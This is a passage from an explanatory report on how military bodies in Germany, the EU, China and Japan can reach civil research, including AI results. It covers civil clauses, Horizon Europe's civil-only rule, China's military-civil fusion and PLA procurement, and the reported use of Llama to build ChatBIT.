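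There seems to be no national count of the projects that universities have turned down because of these clauses, so nobody has measured whether the clauses weaken German defence, as critics say, or keep science peaceful, as supporters say. Even a count would miss the projects that professors never proposed because they knew the rule.

A Bavarian law that took effect in August 2024 forbids the state's public universities to limit their research to civil uses and allows the German and NATO militaries to use the results. Universities are supposed to cooperate with the armed forces, and must do so if the state government finds that national security requires it.

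At the time, no Bavarian university was known to have a civil clause, so the ban had little to abolish. The duty to cooperate could matter more, because a university may now have to help when it would rather not. But compulsion works badly on research, because officials who can make a university sign an agreement still can't make a reluctant scientist have good ideas or mention a promising result that nobody else has noticed.

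In early 2025 a teachers' union, peace groups and about 200 individuals challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court, arguing that it violated academic freedom and the universities' right to run their own affairs. Germany's constitution protects the freedom of research. A university can invoke that protection against a state that orders military work, and a professor can invoke it against a university that forbids such work.

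### The civil rule in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, with a budget of more than €90 billion. Its founding regulation requires its projects to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The EU pays for military research separately, through the much smaller European Defence Fund.

The rule concerns a project's purpose and does not ban dual-use technology. A consortium can get funding for a drone that finds earthquake survivors, even if an army could use the same drone to find soldiers. It cannot get funding to adapt the drone for the army. The programme also requires researchers to make their papers free to read, so a defence ministry can learn of the results at the same time as everyone else.

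Software, data and know-how are different because the consortium's members normally own them. A defence ministry that wanted the drone's control program would have to license it, then pay for the military version from another budget. The civil rule therefore causes delay and duplicated paperwork when somebody tries to turn a result into equipment, though how much delay is unclear.

In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission, which runs the programme, set out three options: improve links between the existing civil and defence programmes, drop the civil rule in parts of the next research programme, or create a new fund just for dual-use work. In July 2025 it proposed a €175 billion programme for 2028 to 2034 that would admit dual-use projects. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to such a change. The civil rule still covers most of the current programme,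 which ends in December 2027.

Supporters of the change say that the separation wastes money because researchers solve the same problem twice. Opponents fear that military priorities would crowd out civil ones, and that security rules would drive away partners from outside the EU. Neither claim has been tested, but comparing how freely dual-use and civil projects in the new programme publish, and with how many foreign partners, would provide good early evidence.

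### What military–civil fusion requires

China's policy of military–civil fusion became a national strategy under Xi Jinping in the mid-2010s. It encourages civil and military laboratories to share equipment, scientists to move between them, and the armed forces to buy from private companies. Chinese security laws also require organisations and citizens to support national defence and cooperate with intelligence work.

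No published Chinese law seems to create a routine for sending every new AI result to a People's Liberation Army (PLA) officer who understands it, though people often conclude that every Chinese laboratory must hand its discoveries to the PLA. The laws give officials strong powers to demand help, but officials must first know what to ask for.

Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, take a much more hostile view of Chinese research than most academics do, and want Congress to cut off funding for Americans who work with certain Chinese institutions. Even they say that it is too simple to treat every Chinese research institution as an arm of the military, and that institutions' ability to support defence programmes, and their official instructions to do so, "vary widely".

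Some Chinese universities are very close to the armed forces. The defence industry's regulator helps to supervise several, including the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing Institute of Technology, and they house laboratories that the state designates for defence. Weapons designers can easily learn of a new AI method developed at one of these universities, but they might never hear of the same method if a provincial hospital's research unit developed it.

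### Where foreign civil research comes in

Stoff and colleagues found nearly 1,800 scientific papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that Americans had written with Chinese defence laboratories, 45 of them in all. Of these papers, 313 acknowledged American federal funding, and the grants behind them totalled at least $943.5 million. Nearly 72% of that money came from NSF. The topics included AI, radar and high-speed computing.

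The dollar figure, about $3 million for each of the 313 papers, counts money that went to American institutions, and much of it probably paid for other work under the same grants. It therefore does not measure how much China gained. As Stoff and colleagues acknowledge, a list of authors gives little idea of what each side contributed, and a paper may appear years after the work.

The result also depends on which institutions count as military. An earlier search by Stoff covered almost the same years but included any Chinese institution with military ties or defence research. It found about 27,000 joint papers, 15 times as many. Foreign partners may not know whether they are working with a military institution, since most of the 45 laboratories omit the word "defence" from their English names.

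Still, the papers give reason to doubt that a civil grant keeps research out of weapons. NSF funded open, unclassified science, and some of it involved people whose job was to serve the PLA. Many Japanese or European projects that publish freely and welcome foreign colleagues could likewise be giving some help to a foreign military while withholding it from their own.

### What China's military buys, and what gets in its way

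Procurement records are more direct evidence of how the PLA obtains AI. In September 2025 Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University published a study of about 2,900 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and their institutes were still the leading suppliers. But about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were outside the traditional defence industry, and many were young private firms. Civil universities also won contracts.

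This is good evidence that the PLA can reach civil AI expertise, but weaker evidence that fusion has closed the gap. The records cover only contracts that the PLA announced, so they leave out the most secret work, and an award does not show that the product worked or that any unit adopted it. The contracts also show that the PLA, like other armed forces, often has to describe a need, invite bids and pay. It would have less reason to advertise if civil laboratories routinely passed on everything useful.

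Companies that want to make weapons or important weapon parts for the PLA have needed a production licence, a place on the military's list of approved suppliers and a secrecy certificate. The certificate is hard to get for firms with foreign owners, including a number of Chinese technology start-ups. In 2018 the government cut the list of products that need a production licence by more than half, evidently because it thought the old rules had kept too many companies out.

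Secrecy also hides military inventions from civil researchers. China keeps defence patents in a separate, secret register. In 2017 it published the first large batch of old ones, more than 2,000, for civil companies to use. Before then, a civil engineer could easily have spent years inventing something that a military institute had already patented.

In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that foreigners had mistaken the strategy's ambitions for its results. In their view, Chinese leaders pushed fusion so hard because the civil and military sectors had worked together so poorly. The Georgetown figures suggest that private firms have become more involved since then. The claim that China has no gap is still unproven, as is any precise estimate of how much narrower its gap is than Europe's.

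### Whether a defence body could use a civil AI result

Suppose a civil laboratory in each place finds a way to make a small AI model recognise vehicles in low-quality satellite images, and has not yet published the method.

| Where | Can a defence body learn of it before publication? | Can a defence body use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Probably, if the project is on the matched list | Yes, but a university may decline to help adapt it |
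| Germany | Mainly through personal contacts or a joint project | Yes, but a civil clause may keep the authors from helping |
| Horizon Europe | Mainly through a partner in the project | Yes, with the owners' permission and money from elsewhere |
| China | Probably, at a university with close defence ties; less surely elsewhere | Yes, but secrecy rules and licences may slow it down |

Japan is better at sharing civil research with its military than its reputation for pacifism suggests, because its civil ministries can regularly discuss unfinished research with defence officials. The United States has comparable legal duties only in certain fields, such as atomic energy and space. Britain's AI Security Institute has defence partners, but it tests companies' models and would not normally see a university's satellite project.

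China's government has the most power to demand a result once it knows about it. A German official can ask for the result, while a Chinese official can impose severe consequences for refusing. But Chinese officials still have to learn of the result first, and nobody has published figures on how often or how quickly they do. There are no such figures for Japan, Germany or the EU either, so the table compares channels and obstacles and cannot rank how well each system performs.

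Most of these differences shrink once the laboratory publishes the method, and they nearly vanish if it also releases the trained model. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a leading PLA institute, had used Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for download, to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the researchers could get a copy without the company's help or permission.
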